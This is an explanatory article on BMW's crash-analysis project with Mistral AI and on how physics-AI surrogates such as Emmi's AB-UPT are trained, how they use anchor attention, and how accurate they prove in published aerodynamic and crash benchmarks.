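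Some press reports assumed BMW was buying a surrogate. In June, Le Monde Informatique's *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests* described the first step as using AI to simulate impacts. It explained Large Industry Models correctly, but then cited Mistral's claim that physics AI cuts work from days to seconds as if the two were the same technology. The Next Web listed BMW among the customers in an article about Emmi's models, which simulate airflow and the deformation of materials. The confusion is understandable because Mistral announced the BMW project and its physics models under the same product name.

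Auffray's article in the French technology magazine LeMagIT, *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests*, was closer to BMW's own account. Auffray wrote that BMW was developing and integrating a foundation model specialised in analysing crash tests. Developers train a foundation model on a broad set of data and then adapt it to particular tasks. Auffray added that BMW was already considering uses in aerodynamics, robotics and production.

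Still, some evidence suggests that BMW wants prediction as well. The best comes from Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), which announced an office in Munich on 28 September. In a passage about physics AI, it says that Mistral is working with BMW there on "crash simulations and engineering AI". Mistral distinguishes physics AI from language models, so it would be odd to use the term for Crash Intelligence alone. But this is Mistral's description, in an announcement meant to impress German industry, and BMW has not said that it has ordered a surrogate.

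Crashtral is weaker evidence. It shows that Mistral can build a surrogate for whole-car crashes, which was not clear in May, and Mistral says customers and partners are starting to evaluate it on their own crash data. But news coverage focused on Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Stellantis was already testing the model, and BFM Bourse's *Stellantis : Mistral AI s'attaque à la simulation de crash automobile* also linked the two companies. BMW could try it too once Mistral releases the weights, which it plans to do in January 2027.

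BMW probably wants a model that can both analyze crash simulations and make some of them unnecessary. It runs 90,000 simulations for one car, so it would benefit from running fewer, and it already owns the training data. Analysis is a sensible place to start because engineers can check the model's answers against existing results.

The two kinds of model can also work together. In the pedestrian-protection workflow, an engineer describes the goal in words to a language model, which runs the other programs. A surrogate trained on crash simulations predicts injuries to a pedestrian's leg from the dimensions of the car's front and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction. A search program uses these predictions to find several promising designs, another program turns them into 3D shapes, and a model that handles both images and text helps compare them. The workflow cuts the time to evaluate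 a design from hours to seconds. It covers only leg injuries, but BMW could combine Crash Intelligence with a surrogate similarly.

### Progress since May

BMW still wrote mostly about aims in its July article, six weeks after the announcement. It said engineers "will be able to" work through complex data faster and in greater depth, but did not report that any development team was using the model every day. Auffray's account goes slightly further, because "integrating" a model means connecting it to the tools engineers already use.

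The Munich office is the clearest sign of further work. It puts Mistral's staff in the same city as BMW's headquarters, which should help because the project depends on engineers explaining twenty years of their own files. Mistral planned to base physics AI and industrial AI research teams there, along with engineers who work directly with customers. It did not say how many staff were on BMW's project. Siemens Energy is another partner in Munich.

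Mistral also began a research partnership with the Technical University of Munich and will use the university's wind tunnel to develop digital twins for car aerodynamics. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real object, updated with sensor readings. The researchers want to combine tunnel measurements with earlier simulations to predict airflow while a test is running. According to Auffray, aerodynamics is one of the uses BMW has in mind for later, but Mistral did not connect the university's project with BMW.

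Neither company has published a speed or accuracy result for BMW's model. Tarmac Life reported that BMW thinks the technology can reduce the time spent analysing simulations, but gave no figure. A useful test of an assistant such as Crash Intelligence would measure how often it picks the right simulations and explanation, and how long engineers take with and without it. For a surrogate, BMW would need to report the error on a car left out of the training data. Mistral has published error figures for Crashtral, but only on public vehicle models.

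Johannes Brandstetter, Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering, gave the most ambitious estimate of the possible gain. He told Dotson that carmakers spend roughly 30% of the time between first design and production on crash simulations, and that AI could cut development from three years to two. But 30% of three years is just under eleven months, so even eliminating crash simulations would not save a full year unless other work also sped up. BMW has not endorsed the estimate.

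### Why BMW still crashes real cars

A solver only approximates a crash. Its results depend on measurements of how each steel stretches and tears, and on assumptions about welds and glue. Real cars also differ slightly from one another when they leave the factory. A neural network trained on the solver's results learns the solver's errors too. If BMW's simulations overestimated the strength of a weld, the network could reproduce their results perfectly and still be wrong about the car. Mistral calls physical tests "the final reference", although each one destroys a prototype.

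Before a carmaker can sell a new model, it has to prove that the car meets legal safety requirements, traditionally by crashing prototypes. BMW Group has begun to replace some of these crash tests with conventional simulations, and says it is the first carmaker in Germany to do so. TÜV SÜD, a technical inspection company, audited the method, and the German Federal Motor Transport Authority then accepted the simulations as equivalent to certain physical tests.

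Before the authority's decision, BMW had checked its simulations against real crashes for around twenty years and had worked on the approval method since 2024. The decision applies to results from a solver, so BMW would presumably have to make a separate case for a neural network's predictions. It has not announced any plan to do so. Mistral does not expect its model to end physical testing either. Neil Ashton, its vice president of computational engineering, told Dotson that engineers could use Crashtral to narrow down their designs and run fewer long simulations before testing real cars.

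Outside organisations also crash-test BMW's cars. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, gave the new iX3 86% for crash protection, Automotive Testing Technology International reported. The car got full marks for side impacts but lost some in the full-width frontal test. BMW's engineers can compare such results with their solver's predictions for the same crashes. If they add the differences to the archive, a Large Industry Model could learn from real crashes as well as simulated ones.

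## How a neural network predicts a simulation's result

Mistral got its physics technology by buying the Linz start-up Emmi AI. Emmi's founders started the company in 2024 and raised €15 million in April 2025. They had worked on problems including power grid stability, injection moulding and car safety tests. LIAA, a Latvian government agency, reported in *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026) that the two companies had a "definitive agreement" on 19 May. Emmi AI said its staff would join Mistral's science and applied AI teams in May and that Linz would become a Mistral office.

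Neither company disclosed the price. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* cites unnamed sources who put it close to €300 million in cash and stock. Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) cites insiders who suggested hundreds of millions. Both reports may rely on the same sources. If the €300 million figure is right, Mistral paid about twenty times what Emmi had raised a year earlier, or nearly €10 million for each of its 30 or so researchers and engineers. Mistral's previous acquisition, the cloud start-up Koyeb, was worth an estimated €24.3 million.

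Emmi's researchers had already published their main design, so competitors can study it too. Mistral mostly paid for the people who know how to adapt that design to a customer's data, and for any work they had not yet published.

### From the drawing to the answer

The table compares the two ways the engineer could predict the airflow around the car with the new wing mirror, using Mistral AI's estimates of how long each takes.

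| Stage | Conventional solver | Trained surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Prepare the computer-aided design (CAD) file | Take points from the surface in the CAD file |
| Mesh | Divide the surrounding air into millions of cells | No mesh needed |
| Conditions | Set the air speed, moving road and turning wheels | Enter only the conditions that varied in the training data |
| Calculation | Queue for a computer cluster, then solve the equations | Pass the points through the network once, on one graphics processor |
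| Time | Hours to weeks | Seconds |
| Result | Pressure and velocity in every cell | Predicted pressure and velocity at any chosen points |

The solver is slow because of the equations. At road speeds, air obeys a simplified form of the Navier–Stokes equations:

∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u + μ∇²u − ∇p + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the air, p is its pressure, μ is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is how quickly the velocity changes at a fixed point. The terms on the right describe the air carrying its own motion along, the friction within it, the push from high pressure towards low, and the outside force. The second equation means that as much air leaves any small region as enters it.

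The first term on the right is the main reason the equation is hard to solve. It makes fast air turbulent, with large swirls breaking up into smaller and smaller ones, and a mesh fine enough to capture them all would require too much computation for any carmaker. Even after approximating the smallest swirls, the solver must still solve a huge set of linked equations.

A trained surrogate predicts pressures and velocities by putting the positions of the points through a fixed series of calculations, without solving any of these equations. The difficult part is training, which finds the right numbers for those calculations.

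### What the network learns

Written as a formula, the task is to find a function f with

f(G, c, x; θ) ≈ y(x)

G is the shape of the car, c is the operating conditions, and x is a position on or around the car. y(x) is the solver's result at that position, such as the pressure. θ stands for the network's parameters, millions of numbers that start out random.

Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average error over all the solved examples:

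L(θ) = average of [f(Gₖ, cₖ, xᵢ; θ) − yₖ(xᵢ)]²

The average runs over the simulations k and the points i within each one. Suppose the solver gives a pressure of −210 pascals at a point on the mirror and the network predicts −180. The error is 30, which contributes 900 to the sum. An error of 10 contributes 100, so squaring gives large errors extra weight in training. Pressure and velocity have different units, so the developers first rescale each quantity to a similar range. Otherwise, the quantity with the largest numbers would dominate the sum.

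The training software then calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for the next car. Emmi's researchers trained one of their models on 400 simulated cars, one at a time, and went through the set 500 times, for a total of 200,000 adjustments. They kept back other cars to test the model on shapes it had not trained on.

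The error measure does not include the Navier–Stokes equations, so the network can learn their effects only from the solver's results in its training examples. In one set of sport utility vehicle (SUV) simulations that Emmi used, the air always arrives at 30 metres per second. A network trained on them can compare shapes at that speed, but has no basis for predicting the effect of a stronger wind. For aircraft wings, the researchers used simulations at angles of 0 to 4 degrees to the oncoming air and gave the network the angle as an extra input.

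### AB-UPT: points, branches and anchors

Emmi's main published design is the Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer, or AB-UPT. *AB-UPT* (Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper, according to Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025). A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It is good at combining information from distant parts of its input, which matters because the shape of a car's bonnet can affect the air behind the boot.

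AB-UPT represents the car and the air around it as a cloud of points. In training, these points come from the solver's mesh, but the network doesn't use information about which cells border each other. It takes only the three coordinates of each point and converts them into a list of 192 numbers. Later stages of the network update this list repeatedly, then compute the pressure from it.

One of the network's three branches, the geometry branch, encodes the car's shape. It selects 16,384 points on the surface, combines each with its near neighbours to capture local details such as the edge of a mirror, and then combines information from all the points.

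The surface branch predicts the pressure and friction on the bodywork, and the volume branch predicts the pressure and motion of the air around it. The researchers separated the branches because the physics differs. Air touching the bodywork moves with it, while air a few centimetres away can move past it quickly. But the surface and the surrounding air also affect each other. For example, low pressure behind the car pulls on the tailgate. The branches therefore exchange information several times before making their predictions.

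The exchange works through attention, the central operation of a transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network calculates three new lists, called a query, a key and a value, from each point's list of numbers. To update one point, it multiplies that point's query by the key of every other point, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each of those points. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the lists, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the network averages the values using those weights.

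For example, a point in the disturbed air behind the mirror might be compared with one point on the mirror's edge, one on the side window and one far above the roof. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the update for the point behind the mirror depends mostly on the mirror's edge. These weights follow from the network's parameters, which training has adjusted to reduce the error. In cross-attention, the queries come from one group of points and the keys and values from another, which is how the surface branch takes in information from the volume branch.

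Attention compares every point with every other, which is a problem for detailed simulations because they have more than 100 million points. AB-UPT avoids this by using full attention only among a small random sample of points, called anchors, usually 16,384 on the surface and 16,384 in the air. Together, the anchors build up a rough picture of the whole flow. Every other point uses cross-attention to the anchors only, and its own values don't affect the anchors or any other point.

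A prediction therefore depends only on the position, the shape and the anchors. The engineer can request values at a few thousand points around the mirror, or at all 140 million. If the full set does not fit in the processor's memory, the software can work through it in batches and get the same answer. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) described surrogates as gaining speed through a controlled loss of resolution. With AB-UPT, though, the engineer can choose any resolution, and the loss is in the accuracy of the values.

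The network has evidently learned something about how the flow varies between anchors, rather than just averaging the values at nearby ones. Alkin and colleagues tested this on simulations of a simplified car body. When they replaced the cross-attention with a weighted average of the three nearest anchors, the squared error in the air's velocity was ten times as large.

On their most detailed car data, the researchers used 12 layers of attention. The first adds information about the car's shape, the next four mix information within and between the surface and the air, and the last seven refine the surface and air predictions separately. The network predicts the pressure and three components of friction at each surface point, and the pressure, three components of velocity and three of vorticity at each point in the air.

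Ordinary arithmetic turns the surface values into air resistance. The software multiplies the pressure and friction on each small patch of bodywork by the patch's area and adds up the parts that push the car backwards. Engineers usually convert this force F into a drag coefficient:

C = 2F/(ρv²A)

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed and A the car's frontal area. At 120 kilometres an hour, a force of 400 newtons on a car with a frontal area of 2.2 square metres gives a coefficient of about 0.27. A mirror that adds 8 newtons raises it by only 0.005, so the network has to be very accurate before an engineer can use it to choose between mirrors. It also has to predict the values at millions of surface points, because adding up only the anchors would give a much rougher total.

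### Working without a mesh

The anchors don't have to come from a mesh. In one experiment, the researchers took the surface anchors from the CAD file and spread the others evenly through the air. They still needed the solver's results for training, but an engineer could then use the trained network on a new car without building a mesh. A conventional solver would fail or give useless results on evenly spaced points.

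However, accuracy fell. The relative error, which is the error as a percentage of the quantity itself, rose from 3.8% to 4.1% for surface pressure and from 5.9% to 6.6% for velocity, but from 35% to 77% for vorticity, the local spin of the air. The researchers describe the loss as "fairly small", which is true only of pressure and velocity.

This is probably because engineers make mesh cells smallest where the flow is most complicated, so a random sample of mesh points puts more anchors in those places than even spacing would. An engineer can therefore probably skip the mesh when predicting the pressure on a bonnet, but skipping it is riskier when studying the swirls behind a mirror.

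### The saving from anchors

The saving is easy to calculate. Take N = 140 million points. Full attention compares each of them with all the others:

N² = 140,000,000² ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons

With M = 16,384 anchors, there are M² comparisons among the anchors and (N − M) × M between the remaining points and the anchors. Together:

M² + (N − M) × M = N × M ≈ 2.3 × 10¹² comparisons

Anchors reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 8,500. A computer making a trillion comparisons a second would need more than five hours for each of the network's 12 layers with full attention, and a little over two seconds with anchors. Storing all the full-attention results for one layer, at two bytes each, would take around 39 petabytes, many times the minimum size BMW gives for its crash archive. Good software avoids storing them all at once, but it still has to calculate them.

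Real running times fall by less, partly because the network also does computations other than attention on each point. On simulations with about 21 million points, a plain transformer took 163 seconds to predict a whole flow. Adding anchors cut this to 2.6 seconds, with the same accuracy.

Training saves even more computation, because the researchers usually trained the network on the anchors alone. With M = 16,384 anchors, each layer in each branch makes M², or about 270 million, comparisons. Training on the detailed car data took about seven hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and used 4 gigabytes of its memory. *CarBench* (2025), a comparison of surrogate models by another group, reports an effective training time of about 5 hours and 40 minutes on the same kind of chip, although this figure came from AB-UPT's developers.

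A solver needs small cells partly to keep the calculation stable. A surrogate doesn't have this problem, which helps explain why one point in 8,500 is enough. Adding anchors helps at first, but the gains shrink. Going from about 4,000 to 8,000 reduced the test error by 8%, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced it by only 2%. With 131,000, the network started to overfit, meaning it got better on the training cars and worse on new ones. Choosing new anchors at random each time helps prevent this, because the network never gets exactly the same input twice.

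These numbers apply to airflow around one type of car. A problem with finer detail might need far more anchors, and the computation would then grow quickly, because doubling the anchors quadruples the comparisons among them.

### Keeping the vortices physical

Vorticity measures how fast the air spins at each point, and around which axis. A tiny paddle wheel floating in the air behind a mirror would turn because the air passes one side of it faster than the other. Mathematically, vorticity is the curl of the velocity:

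ω = ∇ × u

Its first component, for example, is ∂u₃/∂x₂ − ∂u₂/∂x₃, the difference between two rates at which the velocity changes from place to place. Any field calculated this way has zero divergence:

∇·ω = 0

Written out in full, the divergence contains each second derivative of the velocity once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Physically, this means that a line drawn along the axis of the spin cannot begin or end within the flow.

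Nothing forces a network that predicts the three components of ω separately to obey this rule. On the detailed car data, the predicted divergence averaged 587 in the paper's units when it should have been zero, which means that in some places the predictions showed spin appearing without a source.

Alkin and colleagues fixed this by having the network predict only the velocity and calculating the vorticity from it. For each point, the network also predicts the velocity a tiny distance to the left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. The differences between these predictions give the rates of change in the formula for the curl. Anchors make this possible because they allow a prediction at any position, including those that were never in the mesh. The researchers first trained the network without vorticity, then added this calculation in a second stage. The predicted divergence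 fell to zero, and the vorticity was about as accurate as before.

Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues call this "Physics-By-Construction" in *NeuralCFD*, a web page that promotes the method to industry. The constraint rules out one kind of impossible answer, which would be useful to an engineer studying wakes, but it doesn't ensure that the prediction obeys the laws of physics in general. The curl of any velocity field has zero divergence, even if the field is wrong, so a prediction can satisfy the rule perfectly and still put the vortex in the wrong place. The method also doesn't enforce the separate condition ∇·u = 0, under which air can neither appear nor vanish.

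### What the training data cost

Running the solver to produce a surrogate's training examples costs far more than training the surrogate. DrivAerML, the detailed car dataset, contains simulations of about 500 variants of one research car, with around 140 million cells each. Alkin and colleagues estimate that these simulations cost $1 million, or roughly $2,000 each, at Amazon's public price of $3 an hour for each machine. One simulation therefore takes about 670 machine-hours. Training the network once would cost $70, even if an H100 cost $10 an hour.

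The examples in the dataset of simplified car bodies were cheaper, at about $200,000 for 500 simulations, or $400 each. A company can also save money by simulating turbulence in less detail. The cheapest common method calculates only the average flow and estimates the effect of all the swirls. A more expensive method calculates the large swirls directly and estimates only the effect of the small ones. DrivAerML uses the cheap method near the car's surface and the expensive one further away. This combination is the most detailed approach that carmakers use routinely. A surrogate reproduces its solver's errors, so saving money on data could make its predictions less accurate.

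Whether a surrogate pays for itself depends on how many solver runs it replaces. Suppose a company pays for K simulations as training data and then uses the surrogate on n new designs. It sends a share r of them to the solver as a check. Ignoring the small cost of training and running the network, it makes K + rn solver runs instead of n. The two are equal when:

n = K/(1 − r)

If K = 500 and the company checks one design in ten by simulation, it breaks even after about 556 designs. At $2,000 a run, it would have spent $1.1 million by then with or without the network. If it checks half the designs, it breaks even after 1,000.

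This calculation counts only designs that the engineers would otherwise have simulated. If a team would have run only 20 simulations for its new mirror, a million-dollar dataset will never save money on solver runs. Trying 5,000 mirrors could still be worth it, but the gain would have to come from a better car or a shorter project, which is much harder to measure than a computing bill.

A manufacturer with a large archive, such as BMW, has already paid for K and only has to pay to prepare the files. This gives it a big advantage over a newcomer and makes it an attractive customer for Mistral.

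Some evidence suggests that one model can cover a whole family of designs, as Mistral intends. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) describes training one network on simulations of an SUV in two body styles, an estate and a fastback, which has a sloping rear. The network's error in surface pressure was about 10% lower for the estate and 8% lower for the fastback than that of separate networks trained for the same number of steps. The examples of each style evidently helped the network predict the other.

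But all the cars were versions of the same basic vehicle, stretched or squeezed in ten ways chosen with help from Honda. The height changed by up to 15 centimetres, for example, and the ground clearance by up to 3. When the researchers added simulations of the same cars at a quarter of their size, training became unstable, although training on the small cars alone worked. So a carmaker can't assume that adding any kind of data will improve its model. If it adds a van to its range, it will probably have to pay for new simulations and recoup their cost.

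Aircraft may need more examples because the airflow changes so much with speed and angle. *Going with the Speed of Sound*, on which Emmi's co-founder Johannes Brandstetter also worked, introduces more than 30,000 simulations of wings flying close to the speed of sound, and tests AB-UPT and other models. The simulations vary only five features of the wing's shape and two of the oncoming air. At $2,000 each they would have cost over $60 million, so they were presumably much simpler than the car simulations. It would be expensive for an aircraft maker to run such a varied set in as much detail as the car simulations.

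### Where engineers still need the solver

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, while AB-UPT learns to reduce its numerical error against a solver. But AB-UPT is a transformer with the same attention formula as a language model, and it encodes position with a technique common in language models. Mistral AI calls the architecture, training and evaluation of physics AI "fundamentally different" from those of a language model, which is clearly right for training and evaluation but an exaggeration for architecture, at least in AB-UPT's case.

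The version of AB-UPT for the detailed car data has 8.8 million parameters, while Mistral's first language model has about seven billion. AB-UPT can run on modest hardware, but engineers cannot use it to interpret a written specification or explain why one mirror is better than another.

Mistral still recommends solvers for verification and unusual cases, and does not offer physics AI as a full replacement for them. Unusual cases are hard to recognise because AB-UPT produces a complete, plausible-looking flow for any shape, with no indication of how uncertain it is. A solver can also be wrong, but it often fails visibly, for example when the calculation never settles on an answer.

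The engineer therefore needs another rule for deciding when to go back to the solver. A simple one is to check whether the new design lies within the range of the training data. If the training cars had mirrors between 15 and 25 centimetres wide, the engineer can reasonably use the surrogate for a 20-centimetre mirror, but would go back to the solver for a small camera on a stalk. The company can then add that run to the training data, so that the next camera design is closer to designs the surrogate was trained on.

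Other kinds of simulation need changes to the model. The car version of AB-UPT predicts a single value for each quantity at each point, which suits a car driving at a steady speed, but a crash model has to predict how the metal moves from one moment to the next. Alkin and colleagues expect their design to apply well beyond car aerodynamics, because an earlier version handled moving particles and flows that change over time. Neither involves steel beams that fold, tear and hit one another.

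## How accurate learned simulators are

AB-UPT, the surrogate design that Mistral got with Emmi, had surface pressure errors of 0.014%, 3.8% and 13.6% in three published tests. The network was much the same in all three, but the simulations differed, and the researchers divided the error by different quantities.

They usually report a relative error:

relative error = √Σ(prediction − solver's result)² ÷ √Σ(solver's result)²

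The sums run over all the points where the network makes a prediction. The 0.014% comes from a test by Alkin and colleagues in October 2025 on simulated sport utility vehicles (SUVs), in which the predictions were off by about 6.5 pascals on average. For the percentage to be that small, they must have included the full atmospheric pressure, about 101,000 pascals, in the denominator. The atmosphere presses on a parked car too, but engineers only care about the change in pressure that the airflow causes. In this test the air arrived at 30 metres per second. Where it stops against the front of the car, it raises the pressure by ½ρv², or about 540 pascals. The average error is 1.2% of that, which is still good.

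### Tests by AB-UPT's developers

The SUV test used about 2,000 simulations from a public dataset called SHIFT-SUV. Alkin and colleagues trained AB-UPT and rival networks on a random 80% of them, used 10% to monitor the training and tested on the last 10%, or about 200 cars. On estate cars, AB-UPT's average pressure error was 7.4 pascals, compared with 7.7 for a plain transformer and 8.0 for Transolver, which groups points together before comparing them. DoMINO, a model in Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo software, had an error of 43. A larger AB-UPT had an error of 6.5. The smaller AB-UPT took 13.5 hours to train on one H100, and the larger one took 22. Predicting the whole surface took 2 seconds, and predicting the surface and surrounding air together took 34.

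AB-UPT's lead over the plain transformer was only about 4%, which an engineer would hardly notice.

The network predicted lift less accurately. Most of the estate cars had a downward force of more than 200 newtons, but a few had much less, or even a slight upward force. The errors were larger for those cars, probably because the training data contained few like them.

A second dataset, SHIFT-Wing, has 1,698 simulations of an aircraft's wings and fuselage, without engines or a tail. Some are at half the speed of sound and the rest at 85% of it, close to an airliner's cruising speed. Alkin and colleagues trained a separate network for each speed, which took about 25 hours. The predicted drag and lift were never more than 2% off. Predictions of local values were much less accurate, with average errors of about 13% in friction and 10% in air velocity. The total forces can still be accurate because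 they depend heavily on pressure, and because local errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The network also needed little data. At the higher speed, it still predicted lift well when trained on 56 simulations instead of 448, although its errors grew. In an early version of their work on cars, Alkin and colleagues found that a network needed only half as many computationally demanding simulations if it had first trained on ones that took little computing power.

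In one wing experiment, the network was first trained on a mesh that revealed where the shock waves were. Near the speed of sound, the pressure jumps suddenly at these shocks, and the solver had made its mesh finer around them. An engineer with a new wing has no such mesh, because making one requires solving the problem first. When the researchers gave the trained network evenly spaced points instead, its accuracy collapsed. They fixed this by training it with evenly spaced points from the start, and it could then calculate the drag and lift of a new wing in 0.6 seconds.

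### What a 1% error in drag means

Suppose a surrogate's typical error in drag is 1%, or 4 newtons for a car with 400 newtons of air resistance. An engineer uses it to compare two wing mirrors whose true drag also differs by 4 newtons. Overcoming that extra drag for 100 kilometres takes 0.4 megajoules, or 0.11 kilowatt-hours. For an electric car that uses 20 kilowatt-hours over the same distance, this changes the range by about half a percent, and carmakers do work for gains of that size.

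If the errors for the two designs are unrelated, the typical error in the difference is:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 newtons

With normally distributed errors, the engineer would choose the worse mirror about 24% of the time. But the two cars are identical apart from their mirrors, so the network probably makes much the same mistake on both, and the shared part cancels. If σ is the typical error for one car and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the error in the difference is:

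σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the surrogate's errors on two similar designs have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the predicted difference between them is 1.8 newtons, and the engineer chooses the wrong design only about 1% of the time. A surrogate with a 1% error on single designs could therefore be a poor or an excellent guide, depending on how closely its errors are correlated. Alkin and colleagues reported errors only for single designs, so researchers would still need to measure the error in the difference between similar designs.

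They also reported an R² of 1.0 for the wing forces, but the 2% worst case is better evidence of accuracy. R² is one minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so it is easy to get a high score when the designs differ a lot. If drag varied by a typical 40 newtons from car to car, errors of 4 newtons would still give an R² of 0.99. Lift changes a great deal with a wing's angle to the air, which helps explain the high score.

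### An outside comparison

*CarBench* is a more independent test. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Toyota Research Institute compared eleven models on DrivAerNet++, a public dataset of more than 8,000 simulated cars. They trained the models on 5,819 cars and tested them on 1,154, far more than in most earlier comparisons. The cars also vary much more than the SUVs because they come from eight base designs with different underbodies and wheels.

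AB-UPT had the lowest relative error in surface pressure, at 13.6%. A large version of Transolver had 14.6%, the standard Transolver 15.0%, and PointNet, an older and simpler network, 38%. AB-UPT beat the large Transolver on 89% of the test cars. It predicted 10,000 points in 31 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100.

However, Emmi's researchers had supplied the trained AB-UPT network themselves. The MIT and Toyota team reran the evaluation and confirmed the score, but when they trained AB-UPT from scratch, its error was 15.4%, slightly behind both versions of Transolver. They trained each model only once, so part of the gap may be chance. Emmi's researchers may also be better at training their own model. That would benefit Mistral, which now employs them, but a customer can't assume that the published design alone will rank first.

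AB-UPT's error also varies widely across the surface, which the average doesn't show. It was off by about 7 pascals at a typical point, but by more than 90 at the worst 1% of points. Large errors tend to occur near sharp edges and tight curves, such as those of a mirror.

*CarBench* covers only surface pressure at a single air speed, not drag. Its training simulations use the common method that needs the least computing power, and the drag they predict is within 3% to 5% of wind-tunnel measurements, depending on the body style.

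### Why crashes are harder

In steady airflow, a slightly different car usually has slightly different pressures. A crash has several features that break this rule.

Contact between parts is one source of error. Two parts exert no force on each other until they touch, and then the force rises steeply. If the network puts the engine 5 millimetres too far back, it may mistime the engine's impact with the wall behind it, and everything it predicts after that will be wrong.

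Another is buckling, when a beam under pressure suddenly gives way to one side. Training leads a network to average the possible outcomes. Suppose a beam bends 100 millimetres to the left in half the training crashes and 100 to the right in the others, and the network can't tell which will happen. If it always predicts left, its average squared error is half of 200², or 20,000. If it predicts a straight beam, the error is 100², or 10,000, so training favours the straight beam.

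When metal tears or a weld fails, the force takes another route through the car, and parts that were undamaged a moment earlier start to bend. Steel that has already bent also responds differently from fresh steel.

The solver's answers are also uncertain. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with *CarBench*, reports that doubling the solver's time step from half a microsecond to one microsecond raised the peak energy absorbed by a simulated Toyota Yaris from 152 to 181 kilojoules in the same crash. With more careful settings and a more detailed model of the car, the peak force on the wall was still about 15% higher than in physical tests.

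### Published crash models

*Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, 2025) describes an early attempt at Nvidia to model car crashes with neural networks. The networks captured the overall deformation with a tiny fraction of the usual computation, but were less accurate than the solver.

Two larger efforts followed in May 2026. In one, Elrefaie and colleagues published 825 simulations of three complete vehicles driving head-on into a rigid wall. They varied the speed between 50 and 64 kilometres an hour and the thickness of two groups of front-end parts by up to 10%. Their own network, CrashSolver, had the lowest typical error on two of the vehicles and tied for the lowest with another model, GeoTransolver, on the third, the Yaris.

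| Vehicle | Test crashes | Typical error in position | Error as a share of movement | Error as a share of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 50 | 22 mm | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dodge Neon | 25 | 33 mm | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| Chevrolet Silverado | 15 | 62 mm | 17.1% | 3.1% |

The last column looks best because it divides the error by each point's distance from a fixed origin. If a point starts 4 metres from the origin and moves half a metre in the crash, an error of 5 centimetres is 10% of the movement but only about 1% of the distance from the origin. Elrefaie and colleagues warn about this, and point out that large parts of a car hardly move in a crash, which lowers the average error. The errors are probably larger in the crumpling front end.

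The other study, *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (Akhare, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), came from Nvidia, General Motors and the University of Notre Dame. It used 150 simulations of a car's bare metal body hitting a barrier at 56 kilometres an hour. The designs differed only in the thickness of 33 front-end parts, which the researchers varied by up to 20%. They held back only 5% of the simulations, seven or eight crashes, for the final test.

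Their best network had a relative error of 0.9%, but this probably makes it look more accurate than it is, because it predicts positions. The researchers also measured the error at the toe pan, the sloping piece of floor under the driver's feet. They give no units, but if the figures are in metres and seconds, as seems likely from their size, the typical error there was about 27 millimetres, and the error in acceleration was about 36 metres per second squared, or 3.6 times gravity. In the invented BMW example, the engineer was trying to explain why the footwell had moved 20 millimetres further in. This network might have missed a change that small, unless it made the same error on both versions of the car.

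Akhare and colleagues also compared ways of predicting how a crash unfolds over time. A network can predict one step at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next, but small errors build up. On the car, this worked for 14 steps but failed at 25. A network that predicted all the steps at once from the undamaged car was more reliable and much faster to train, but nothing in such a network forces each moment to follow from the one before.

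### Designs unlike the training data

A surrogate is most likely to fail on a design unlike its training examples. *CarBench* trained Transolver on estates and notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and then tested it on fastbacks. The relative error was 49%, compared with 15% when the training data included all three body styles. When Transolver was trained on estates and fastbacks and tested on notchbacks, the error was only 17%.

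Some of the loss in accuracy came from having less training data. The network that failed on fastbacks was trained on 2,231 cars, while the one that did well on notchbacks was trained on 5,374. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of cars from that of their variety, and the researchers did not run it on AB-UPT.

The two crash studies from May contain no such test. The researchers trained and tested their networks on versions of the same vehicle, so the results show only how well a network predicts outcomes for designs that fall between known ones.

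Checking a design's dimensions against the training data would not have caught the SUVs with unusual lift, because their dimensions came from the same ranges as the training cars'. Only the lift set them apart, and an engineer doesn't know a design's lift in advance.

A common way around this is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. For a car similar to those in the training data, five networks might predict a drag of 396, 399, 401, 398 and 402 newtons, a typical spread of 2 newtons. For an unusual car, they might predict 380, 415, 396, 441 and 402, a spread of 23. The engineer would trust the first prediction and send the second car to the solver. Training five copies of a network like AB-UPT costs only a few hundred dollars. But the networks can all be wrong in the same way, because they learned from the same examples.

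Another method gives a margin of error. The company keeps back 99 solved cars, measures the surrogate's error on each, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the 95th as the margin. For a new car of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that the error will be no larger. Because the guarantee depends on the new car being similar to the 99, it is weakest for the unusual designs that worry engineers most.

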